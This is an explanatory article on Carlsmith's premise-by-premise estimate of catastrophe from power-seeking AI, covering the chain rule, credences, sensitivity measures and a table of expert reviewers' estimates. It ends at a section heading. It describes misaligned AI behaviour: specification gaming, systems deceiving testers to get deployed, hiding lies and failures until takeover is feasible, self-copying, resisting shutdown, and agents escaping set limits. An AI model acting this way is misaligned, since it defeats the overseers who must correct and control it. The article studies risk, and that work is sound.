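# How much each step after misalignment drives published estimates of AI catastrophe

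## What is a premise-by-premise estimate of AI catastrophe?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters have estimated its probability at anywhere from a tiny fraction of 1 percent to more than 75 percent. Some simply name a number. Others build a premise-by-premise estimate, in which they split the route to catastrophe into steps, or premises, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities together. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

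A small failure shows why estimates of AI catastrophe are broken into steps. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how the program learned to drive in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this scored better than racing. Researchers call this specification gaming: a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not its intent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives two more examples. A program tasked with minimizing the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its own head. Another, which was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, turned the red brick on end because its reward depended on the height of that brick's top.

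A game-playing AI that steers its boat in circles threatens nobody. Several more things must be true before a flawed objective leads to a machine ending human control. The system must be capable enough for its actions to matter outside a game. It must make plans and understand the world well enough to recognize that power over people would help it carry them out. The flaw in its objective must be subtle enough that people still put the system to serious use, but the system must then depart drastically from what they wanted. People must permanently fail to stop it, and the resulting world must be bad. In 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems game their objectives, but no case in which the outcome had been catastrophic. Evidence for this first step is some evidence for the whole sequence, but how much depends on the other steps.

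### The chain rule

The arithmetic for combining the links rests on conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Take a town behind a levee. In any given year the chance of very heavy rain is 50 percent. If the rain comes, the chance that the levee fails is 40 percent. If the rain comes and the levee fails, the chance that water reaches the hospital is 50 percent. Out of 100 such years, 50 bring the rain, the levee fails in 20 of those, and the hospital floods in 10 of those 20. The answer is 10 percent, or 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5. In general, for three steps A, B and C,

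P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of steps.

The conditions after the bar are easy to leave out, and leaving them out can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose the levee fails only in years of heavy rain, and the hospital floods only when the levee fails. Out of 100 years, 50 have heavy rain, the levee fails in 20, and the hospital floods in 10. The chance of a flooded hospital in a given year is therefore 10 percent. Multiplying 50, 20 and 10 percent gives only 1 percent, because it counts the chance of heavy rain three times and the chance that the levee fails in heavy rain twice. With the conditions included, the rule is exact even if the steps depend on each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point explicitly for AI catastrophes.

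The conditions are harder to keep in mind for AI than for levees, because each step assumes a world less like today's. Someone estimating whether AI systems that have started to seize power would go on to disempower humanity has to assume that such systems exist, that safe ones are hard to build, and that the unsafe ones have already done enormous damage. If they instead estimate the probability for today's world, they are answering a different question, and the result should not be multiplied with the other estimates.

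### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about one kind of machine, which he calls an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
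- Strategic awareness: its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, plans, but it models only the game, so it is not an APS system. Carlsmith deliberately made the criteria easy to meet. Some APS systems might not be very dangerous, even taken together, and he asks readers to bear that in mind when they choose their probabilities.

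Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is bad at its job but not misaligned. A program that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during storms is misaligned. People may suffer for it, but the program doesn't try to gain control of anything. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that do, for example by hacking into more computers, copying themselves or resisting shutdown. He calls a system "practically PS-misaligned", where PS stands for power-seeking, if it will seek power in ways its designers did not intend, on inputs that it will actually meet in use. Many writers use "misaligned" more loosely, and the looser sense supports much weaker conclusions. Thorstad gives the example of a system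 that values people's drinking green tea slightly too highly, which is misaligned by some definitions but implies nothing about the fate of humanity.

With those terms fixed, the six premises read as follows in plain words. Each assumes that the ones above it are true.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Upstream |
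| 2. Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and deploy them. | Upstream |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Upstream |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and cause, say, more than 1 trillion dollars of damage in total. | Bridging |
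| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking adds up until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Bridging |
| 6. Catastrophe | The loss is an existential catastrophe. | Bridging |

The upstream premises lead to a misaligned system that somebody would be tempted to use. The bridging premises lead from that system to catastrophe, and they depend much more on how people respond once things start to go wrong. A trillion dollars in damage is far from the end of human control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone 16 trillion dollars.

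Disempowerment has to be permanent, so a seizure of power that people later reverse does not count. Neither does an arrangement in which humanity knowingly chooses to share power with AI systems, which Carlsmith thinks might one day be the right choice. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilization could realistically reach. Extinction would qualify, and so might a future in which people survive, comfortably or not, but have no further say in what happens. The Catastrophe premise needs its own probability because a person could accept all the earlier premises and still expect the AI systems in charge to make something good of the future. One reason for that hope is the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to see and pursue what is right, but Carlsmith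 thinks this is a bad reason to expect such minds to agree.

Thorstad, who disputes the argument, restates the same six claims without the conditions. This doesn't affect his attempt to show that the case for some of the claims is weak, but multiplying the claims' probabilities without the conditions would give an invalid estimate.

### Where deployment fits

The six premises seem to omit a step, because none of them states that people actually deploy a misaligned system. Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence, and he devotes a chapter to whether anyone would deploy a misaligned one. He compares AI to aircraft. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would avoid flying instead of crashing constantly. A technology can be very hard to make safe and still hurt few people, because few people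 use it.

Yet Alignment difficulty is about systems that *look* attractive to deploy, and High-impact failures is about systems already deployed. The decision to deploy falls into the gap. In practice most of it ends up in the High-impact failures number. A misaligned system, in Carlsmith's sense, will by definition seek power if somebody deploys it, so what remains open at that premise is whether anybody does, and whether the damage reaches a trillion dollars. (A system might also break out of its test environment without anyone's decision, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment.)

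But a forecaster who trusts companies to be careful might count some of that trust one row higher, reasoning that a suspect system would not look attractive in the first place and so lowering the estimate for Alignment difficulty. Carlsmith partly does this, mentioning regulation, legal liability and decision-makers' fear for their own safety when he explains his number for that premise. Two people with the same opinion about corporate caution can therefore enter it under different premises, which makes their tables appear to disagree more than they do.

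### What the totals mean

Two people may both put the risk at 10 percent for very different reasons. One may doubt that APS systems will exist by 2070 but think that humanity would almost certainly lose control of them, while the other assumes the systems will exist and expects people to catch nearly every failure. Listing the premises shows this disagreement, which a single overall estimate hides. Carlsmith writes that he offered numbers to make disagreement more productive, and he asks readers to hold them lightly. Some critics argue that multiplying many steps makes the final estimate too low.

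A premise-by-premise estimate can also have an implied total, which is the product of the premise probabilities, and a different stated total, which is the overall figure the estimator reports. Carlsmith's implied total in April 2021 was about 5 percent. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he did not update the premise probabilities in the report, so the newer stated total has no published breakdown.

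The gap between the overall estimate and the product of the premise estimates can be larger for groups. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm, asked superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, to assess the six premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The group's median probability for the whole argument was 1 percent, while its medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent.

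A gap of that sort need not mean that anyone has made a mistake, because multiplying the median probabilities for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's own product. For example, if three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 10 and 90 percent, 90 and 10 percent, and 10 and 10 percent, the median for each premise is 10 percent, which implies a total of 1 percent. But the forecasters' own products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a median of 9 percent. Forecasters may also have judged the overall question directly, without multiplying, or estimated later premises without assuming the earlier ones were true.

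Neither total covers every way in which AI could end badly. The product is the probability of one route, on which all six premises hold. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI, since somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system too limited to count as APS might still seek power. His figure also excludes human misuse of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that the full risk is the probability of catastrophe by the specified route plus the probability of catastrophe by any other, and that leaving out the second term amounts to claiming it is zero.

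A total also depends on the date and condition attached to it. Carlsmith's figure is for catastrophe by 2070, so it is lowered by the chance that nobody can build APS systems by then. A figure conditional on advanced AI leaves out that chance, so it will be higher for the same person. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, could report either 10 percent (unconditional) or 20 percent (conditional).

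Published pairs of estimates are seldom directly comparable. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's argument a 1 percent chance of coming true by 2070. They also gave a 6 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. Division can't convert one answer into the other, because the second question adds a condition, allows 130 more years and concerns a different kind of system. The group put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80 percent and the chance of AGI by then at 40 percent.

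### The estimates

Carlsmith put numbers on his own premises in 2021. A dozen reviewers he invited to comment, including Thorstad, gave their own estimates, as did 21 superforecasters, who finished their last round in May 2023. In 2022, David Froolow reworked the calculation with a range of probabilities for each step instead of a single number. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave separate probabilities in 2023 for an AI takeover and for other ways humanity might spoil its future. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start instead with scenarios in which humanity survives and ask how likely each one is. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked domain experts and superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of various extinction events, and the two groups' estimates remained far apart.

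## How does Carlsmith's model reach 5 percent, and which steps matter most in it?

In April 2021, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability. The product of the six is 5.1 percent. The table starts with 1,000 imaginary futures and, at each premise, removes those in which the premise is false.

| Premise | Credence (April 2021) | Futures that drop out | Futures left |
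|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 350 | 650 |
| Incentives | 80% | 130 | 520 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 312 | 208 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 73 | 135 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 81 | 54 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 3 | 51 |

Of the 1,000 futures, 208 (about 21 percent) satisfy the upstream premises, and 51 of those 208 (about 25 percent) also satisfy the bridging premises. The steps after misalignment therefore lower the total almost as much as the steps before it. Carlsmith gave humanity about a 75 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe even if people have strong reasons to build APS systems and unsafe but tempting ones are much easier to make than safe ones.

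### Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty

Carlsmith gave less argument for Timelines than for any other step. He based his 65 percent on his own view of AI progress and on forecasts available in 2021, and he encouraged readers who disagreed to use their own number. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had built a model that gave a more than 65 percent chance of "transformative" AI by 2070. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast was a 54 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. In 2017, AI experts' median probability that machines would take over all human work by 2066 ranged from 3 percent to more than 50 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65 percent, but he thought a number under 10 percent would be strangely confident.

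Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in his 80 percent estimate for Incentives. If people want tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer fire-resistant ones. Developers might likewise end up with planning, strategically aware systems because that is the cheapest way to get something else they want, or because these abilities emerge on their own in any sufficiently sophisticated system. But he put most weight on the usefulness of such systems. Running a company or a scientific experiment requires predicting the results of different actions and choosing among them, and an AI that can't do this can't take over much of the work.

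The 20 percent of doubt is mainly about whether people can get the same work done without APS systems. A company could replace its chief executive's planning with specialised programs, one to propose plans, one to predict their effect on earnings, and one to check whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal. This avoids the problem only if the programs don't form an APS system when combined, and Carlsmith thinks they easily could. He also distrusts intuitions about which abilities a task requires. In 2021 it was unclear whether the programs that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though people might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning.

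Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40 percent, although he expects full alignment to be very hard. A fully aligned system, in his terms, would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input. His premise concerns the less demanding standard of good behaviour on the inputs a system actually meets, which designers can reach partly by limiting the system's capabilities and access. Someone who hires a contractor doesn't need the contractor to care about their savings, because they can pay for the work without sharing their bank password. Withholding access works less well if the contractor is an excellent hacker, and the same is true of AI systems as they become more capable.

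Machine learning makes it difficult to control a system's objectives directly, because developers search for systems that perform well and don't choose those systems' objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained on mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit. It may learn to look for green arrows, and go to the wrong place when somebody moves the arrow. Developers also understand little of what happens inside such systems. And if deployment would further a system's objectives, the system has a reason to behave well during testing, whatever it would do afterwards.

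Carlsmith also saw reasons to doubt the premise. Developers might have decades to make progress, and he thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training could help a lot. The premise also requires unsafe systems to look attractive to deploy. A system that deceives its testers must care about what happens after the test, expect to gain from deployment, and get past people who are looking for this behaviour. He didn't know how common that combination would be. An unsafe system could also look attractive for other reasons, such as being so profitable that its owners overestimate their control over it, but he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems and fear of liability to deter many companies.

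### High-impact failures

Carlsmith's 65 percent for High-impact failures is higher than his 40 percent for Alignment difficulty because it assumes the earlier steps hold. In that case, developers are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed, and at least some people are tempted to deploy them. The step then requires the resulting failures to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost Carlsmith gives for the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Many systems can contribute to the total, so no single accident has to be that large.

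People would probably see smaller failures first, which is one reason to doubt that things would get that far. These warning shots are harmful but correctable, and could prompt people to act before a worse failure. For example, a laboratory might notice that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, shut the system down and investigate. Carlsmith expected weak systems to produce more warning shots than strong ones, because weak systems are worse at predicting when they will get caught. He expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, so the premise can only be true if people respond to them inadequately.

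Large failures are also expensive for whoever causes them. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company an estimated 20 billion dollars directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Severe enough AI failures could harm the decision-makers and their families, which gives them a personal reason to prevent such failures, just as everyone making a doomsday virus has a reason to keep it in the laboratory. Even if these incentives fail, the AI systems may have limited abilities, or goals too short-term to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile.

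Carlsmith still thinks it is too optimistic to rely on warning shots. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and an easy fix might only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it might learn to tell only the lies that nobody detects. A fall in incidents could then mean either that alignment techniques have improved or that newer systems are better at predicting which behaviour people will notice. In the worst case there might be hardly any warning shots, because seeing why power is useful takes about as much understanding as seeing why to avoid getting caught.

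People might also recognise the danger and carry on. Carlsmith compares AI to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since damage from an AI system could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever deployed it, which would help in holding people responsible.

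The temptation to deploy misaligned AI could be very strong. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and win elections for people who reward them properly, but they would take power in some circumstances. During a pandemic, many people would want to use them despite the danger. Politicians who refused would lose to rivals who didn't, and companies would face the same pressure. Carlsmith expects the least cautious developers of APS systems to deploy first and pressure the rest to follow.

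The number of developers also matters, because small risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers each run an independent 5 percent risk of a very damaging failure. The chance that at least one has such a failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Developers' risks are not really independent, because a shared technical solution could protect them all and a shared flaw could expose them all. But the example shows why widespread caution is not enough to make High-impact failures unlikely if there are many exceptions.

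### Disempowerment

Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance that power-seeking on this scale would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, partly because AI systems that seek power may fail to get it. An AI system that hacks better than any person would still have to defeat cyberdefences that other AI systems help to run. A system that outperforms the best individual scientists may still lose to large organisations equipped with the best available technology. Developing new weapons takes laboratories, materials and time, and is hard to hide. Other power-seeking AI systems might also get in the way, since they wouldn't necessarily be on the same side.

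Some of these obstacles would shrink as automation spread. If machines already ran the factories, vehicles and weapons, an AI system would need fewer human helpers to use them, and it could pay, persuade or threaten people to get the help it still needed. Copies of one system might coordinate better than any group of humans. AI systems could even gain influence largely peacefully, by selling valuable services. Humans could also lose control without one system defeating all the others, just as chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them even though no single human rules the world. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be precarious if most of the strongest systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth.

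Much depends on how people respond to the first serious damage. Failures can set off what Carlsmith calls corrective feedback loops, in which companies recall products, lawmakers write new rules, governments sign agreements, and developers change how they build the next system. Countries have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents led the United States and others to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than was wise. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have predicted more countries with nuclear weapons, and more use of them, than the world had seen by 2021. Societies have avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. A frightening enough AI failure might produce a response that looks politically impossible beforehand, such as a worldwide ban on certain automated systems.

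These loops can fail in several ways:

- Capabilities could improve too quickly. If AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors, governments may still be responding to one generation of systems when a much stronger one arrives.
- Safety could cost too much. Researchers call the extra expense or lost performance of a safe system an "alignment tax". If the tax is high and countries don't coordinate, careful developers fall behind careless ones, and so do people who use safe systems to defend themselves against unsafe ones.
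- Failures could stay hidden. A system with long-term objectives might behave well for years after deployment because it would lose a confrontation. If other systems' failures later throw society into disorder, the same system might find that it now has a good chance of winning.

People might also settle for a partial solution, sharing power with a misaligned system they can't remove, such as one that has copied itself so widely that getting rid of it would mean shutting down the internet. Carlsmith doubts that such an arrangement would last, because a system that has taken power against people's wishes would usually have reasons to take more.

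The 40 percent is conditional, so it already accounts for people having received warnings and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. That failure is evidence that they are bad at correcting such problems, or that the problems are hard to correct. Carlsmith describes the situation as dire, but thinks the world might still manage to correct it.

### Catastrophe

Carlsmith gave 95 percent to the claim that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much. It might not be a catastrophe if the AI systems had good lives of their own, shared some human values, or treated people well because intelligent agents often do better by cooperating. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to depend on cooperation when the AI systems are much more powerful than the people, and he points out that intelligent, strategic humans have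 committed many atrocities. Against the hope that greater intelligence leads to better goals, he gives the example of a chess program designed to lose. Making it smarter would make it better at losing, but wouldn't make it try to win.

The probability of this premise also depends on whose future counts. The blogger rileyharris (2023), in *Summary*, points out that Toby Ord, whose definition Carlsmith borrows, includes in "humanity" any new moral agents that people create. If misaligned AI systems are such agents and build a good future, their takeover might not be a catastrophe by Ord's definition. Two people could therefore agree completely on how AI systems would behave and still give this premise very different probabilities, because they value different things.

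### Measuring a step's influence

Because the model multiplies the probabilities of its steps, the same proportional change in any step has the same effect on the total. Raising Timelines by a tenth, from 65 to 71.5 percent, raises the total by a tenth, from 5.1 to 5.7 percent. Raising Disempowerment by a tenth, from 40 to 44 percent, does the same. A step's influence therefore depends on how far its probability could plausibly move.

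A step's headroom is the factor by which the total would grow if that step became certain, which equals 1 divided by its credence. A step at 40 percent has a headroom of 2.5, so making it certain would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 12.8 percent. Making Catastrophe certain would multiply the total by only 1.05. The combined headroom of several steps is the product of their headrooms, which is 4.8 for the upstream premises and 4.0 for the bridging premises.

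Headroom measures only how much the total could rise. The catastrophe step has almost none, but somebody who put it at 30 percent, perhaps because they expect AI systems to build a good future, would cut the total to 1.6 percent. A one-at-a-time swing covers both directions by giving the range of totals that results from moving one step between a low and a high value with the others fixed.

The choice of low and high values for each step can determine the result, so it helps to begin by treating every step alike. Suppose there is evidence for each premise that is three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. This evidence triples the odds of the premise. For a step at 40 percent, the odds rise from 2 to 3 to 6 to 3, or 67 percent. Equally strong evidence against the premise lowers the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 percent.

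| Premise | Headroom | Total if the step were certain | Total after evidence against | Total after evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1.54 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| Incentives | 1.25 | 6.4% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 2.5 | 12.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| High-impact failures | 1.54 | 7.9% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| Disempowerment | 2.5 | 12.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Catastrophe | 1.05 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 5.3% |

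By both measures, the most influential steps in Carlsmith's model are Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, one from each half of the argument. This follows from the credences Carlsmith gives them, because a step's probability has more room to move when the estimator is unsure about it than when they are nearly certain.

Real disagreement can be much wider than this. The reviewers Carlsmith invited put the probability of Disempowerment anywhere from 20 to 95 percent. With his other credences unchanged, that range would give totals from about 2.6 to about 12 percent.

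Changing one probability at a time can also understate how much a change of opinion affects the total, because one opinion may bear on several steps. High-impact failures and Disempowerment both depend on how well people respond to misbehaving AI systems. Someone who trusts governments and companies less than Carlsmith does might raise High-impact failures to 80 percent and Disempowerment to 60 percent. The first change alone raises the total to 6.3 percent, the second alone raises it to 7.7 percent, and both together raise it to 9.5 percent.

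Headroom and swings describe one person's model. To find out which step explains the differences *between* people, a reader needs another measure, the share of the spread. Take two imaginary estimators and an argument with only two steps:

| | Step A | Step B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Ben | 40% | 10% | 4% |

Ann's total is 16 times Ben's, which is four doublings. Step A accounts for one of them, because 80 is twice 40. Step B accounts for three, because 80 is eight times 10. So step A accounts for 25 percent of the spread and step B for 75 percent.

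Counting doublings amounts to taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the total, T, is the sum of the logarithms of the steps, and this allows the same calculation for any number of people:

share of step *i* = Cov(log pᵢ, log T) / Var(log T)

Here pᵢ is a person's probability for step *i*. The variance, Var, measures how widely the log totals differ between people. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the log of a step's probability varies with the log total. The covariances of all the steps add up to the variance of the log total, so the shares add up to 100 percent.

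A step's share is negative if people with high totals tend to give that step a low probability. Suppose Ann had put step A at 40 percent and Ben had put it at 80 percent, with step B unchanged. Their totals would be 32 and 8 percent, only two doublings apart. Step A's share would be minus 50 percent, because it brings the totals closer together, and step B's would be 150 percent.

Logarithms also give a lot of weight to very small numbers. A drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent counts as much as a drop from 10 percent to 1 percent, although the second is ten times as large in percentage points. A few estimators with tiny totals can therefore dominate the shares for a group.

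### Carlsmith's own range and later revision

Carlsmith tested his model with low-end and high-end credences for the premises, and the totals ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate also moved between about 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Soon after the report came out, Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, gave a lower bound of 0.1 percent, which is below both ranges.

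A range this wide doesn't require extreme views about any single premise. If all six premises had the same probability, each would need to be about 61 percent for a total of 5 percent, 86 percent for a total of 40 percent, and 46 percent for a total of 1 percent. Someone moderately more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise would get a total several times higher than his.

Carlsmith also said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI but don't fit all six premises. In an exchange with a reader, he named Incentives and Alignment difficulty as the premises most likely to be false if the catastrophe happens anyway. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. The bridging premises are true in almost any catastrophe of this kind, so convincing evidence against Disempowerment would remove nearly all of the risk,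 while convincing evidence against Incentives would leave some of it.

In May 2022, Carlsmith announced a higher estimate of more than 10 percent. To reach 10 percent by changing one credence, he would have had to raise Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment from 40 to 78 percent, because making any other single premise certain would leave the total too low. Even making both Timelines and Incentives certain would give slightly less than 10 percent. At least one of the other four premises must therefore have gone up, unless his new figure counts some catastrophes that fall outside the six premises.

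Carlsmith later condensed the report for an Oxford University Press essay collection, as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*. When rileyharris summarised the argument in October 2023, the overall estimate was still more than 10 percent by 2070. The April 2021 credences are therefore a detailed record of Carlsmith's views at the time, and they imply less risk than he has reported since.

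### Timelines and Incentives in 2026

Time has produced the most evidence on the upstream premises, which concern building APS systems. By September 2023, as rileyharris noted, the Metaculus forecast for human-level machines by 2040 had risen from 54 percent to above 90 percent, and the median date for the first "weakly general" AI system had moved from 2038 to 2027. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions put that date at August 2028. Forecasters have stopped bringing the date forward, but they still expect such a system within about two years, more than four decades before Carlsmith's deadline.

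An APS system, unlike a weakly general AI, has to perform its tasks well enough to automate them almost completely. People can reasonably disagree about whether any system has reached that level, but the Timelines step doesn't require one to exist today, since its deadline is 2070.

The Incentives step has changed at least as much. In 2021, existing AI systems either didn't plan or lacked strategic awareness. Carlsmith counted this as a reason for doubt, because it might have hinted at which kinds of system would be economically important. AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, such as software projects. This is strong evidence that planning is useful and that people will pay for it. It is weaker evidence about strategic awareness, which also requires a system to use its understanding of power when it plans. But language models learn from enormous amounts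 of text about human affairs, and Carlsmith had already said that such training is badly suited to keeping a system ignorant of its situation. In 2026, some agents broke out of the limits set for them, which suggests that some can already act on what they know.

Granting both premises means setting them to 100 percent and keeping the other four credences:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

If both premises are certain, the total rises from about 5 to about 10 percent. Some remaining doubt makes little difference, since the total is still 8.9 percent with both premises at 95 percent and 8 percent with both at 90 percent.

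This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, which is unlikely. Carlsmith put Alignment difficulty at 40 percent partly because he thought researchers might have 50 years to work on the problem. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time, and developers would be building the systems with the machine-learning methods that he considered especially hard to control. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 for something to go wrong. But if progress is gradual after they arrive, people would have longer to learn from warning shots in systems that are still weak enough to correct.

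Treating Timelines and Incentives as certain also changes which steps matter most. In 2021, making all the upstream premises certain would have raised Carlsmith's estimate by a factor of 4.8, slightly more than the 4.0 for the bridging premises, which cover the steps after misalignment. Now Alignment difficulty is the only uncertain upstream premise, and the upstream factor falls to 2.5. The bridging factor is still 4.0, so the steps after misalignment account for most of the gap between Carlsmith's 10 percent and certainty.

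## Which steps separate the expert reviewers?

Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to assign their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and published twelve responses between 2021 and 2023. The overall estimates range from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. Nearly all the reviewers used the same six premises, so a reader can trace most of the disagreement to particular steps.

### The reviewers and their answers

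Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed disagreements with Carlsmith, whether they were more or less worried than he was. It approached others to learn how thoughtful readers from different backgrounds would react, and it told the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, that reviews from its staff were welcome. It did not try to draw a representative sample or prioritize mainstream machine-learning researchers.

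Four of the twelve reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Eli Lifland is a forecaster, Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks. Daniel Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner was relatively new to the subject. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

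Most reviewers read the report and then filled in a standard questionnaire, as Aschenbrenner did in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (August 2021). For each premise, Open Philanthropy listed the earlier premises to assume, to help reviewers avoid leaving out the conditions. It also explained that if you think an event is less than 10 percent likely, you would rather bet on a ten-sided die landing on 1 than on the event, for the same prize. Carlsmith then added replies to the reviews, so readers can see his responses to many of the disagreements.

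The table lists the answers in percent, from the highest stated total to the lowest. The upstream product is the first three premises multiplied together, and the bridging product is the last three multiplied together.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Upstream product | Bridging product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
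| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | – | – | – | 81 | 95 | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 52 | 84 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 23 | 40 | 9 |
| Carlsmith (April 2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 21 | 25 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 22 | 16 | 3.5 |
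| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2.4 | 71 | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 (engineer) | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 36 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 3.6 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | – | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.00002 |

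Soares merged several steps. He gave 95 percent to something like Alignment difficulty, assuming only Timelines, and another 95 percent to all the later steps combined. Wallace gave no number for Catastrophe, so his 71 percent covers only High-impact failures and Disempowerment. Anonymous 2 gave no number for Alignment difficulty, and may have misunderstood the Catastrophe premise.

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the overall risk at about 2 percent, but for different reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, though he would expect humanity to lose control if people did build them and alignment proved hard. Anonymous 1 is nearly certain that APS systems will be built and thinks they will be hard to align, but expects people to stop the failures before they do a trillion dollars of damage. Evidence of rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's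 estimate a lot and hardly change Anonymous 1's.

### Each premise's share of the spread

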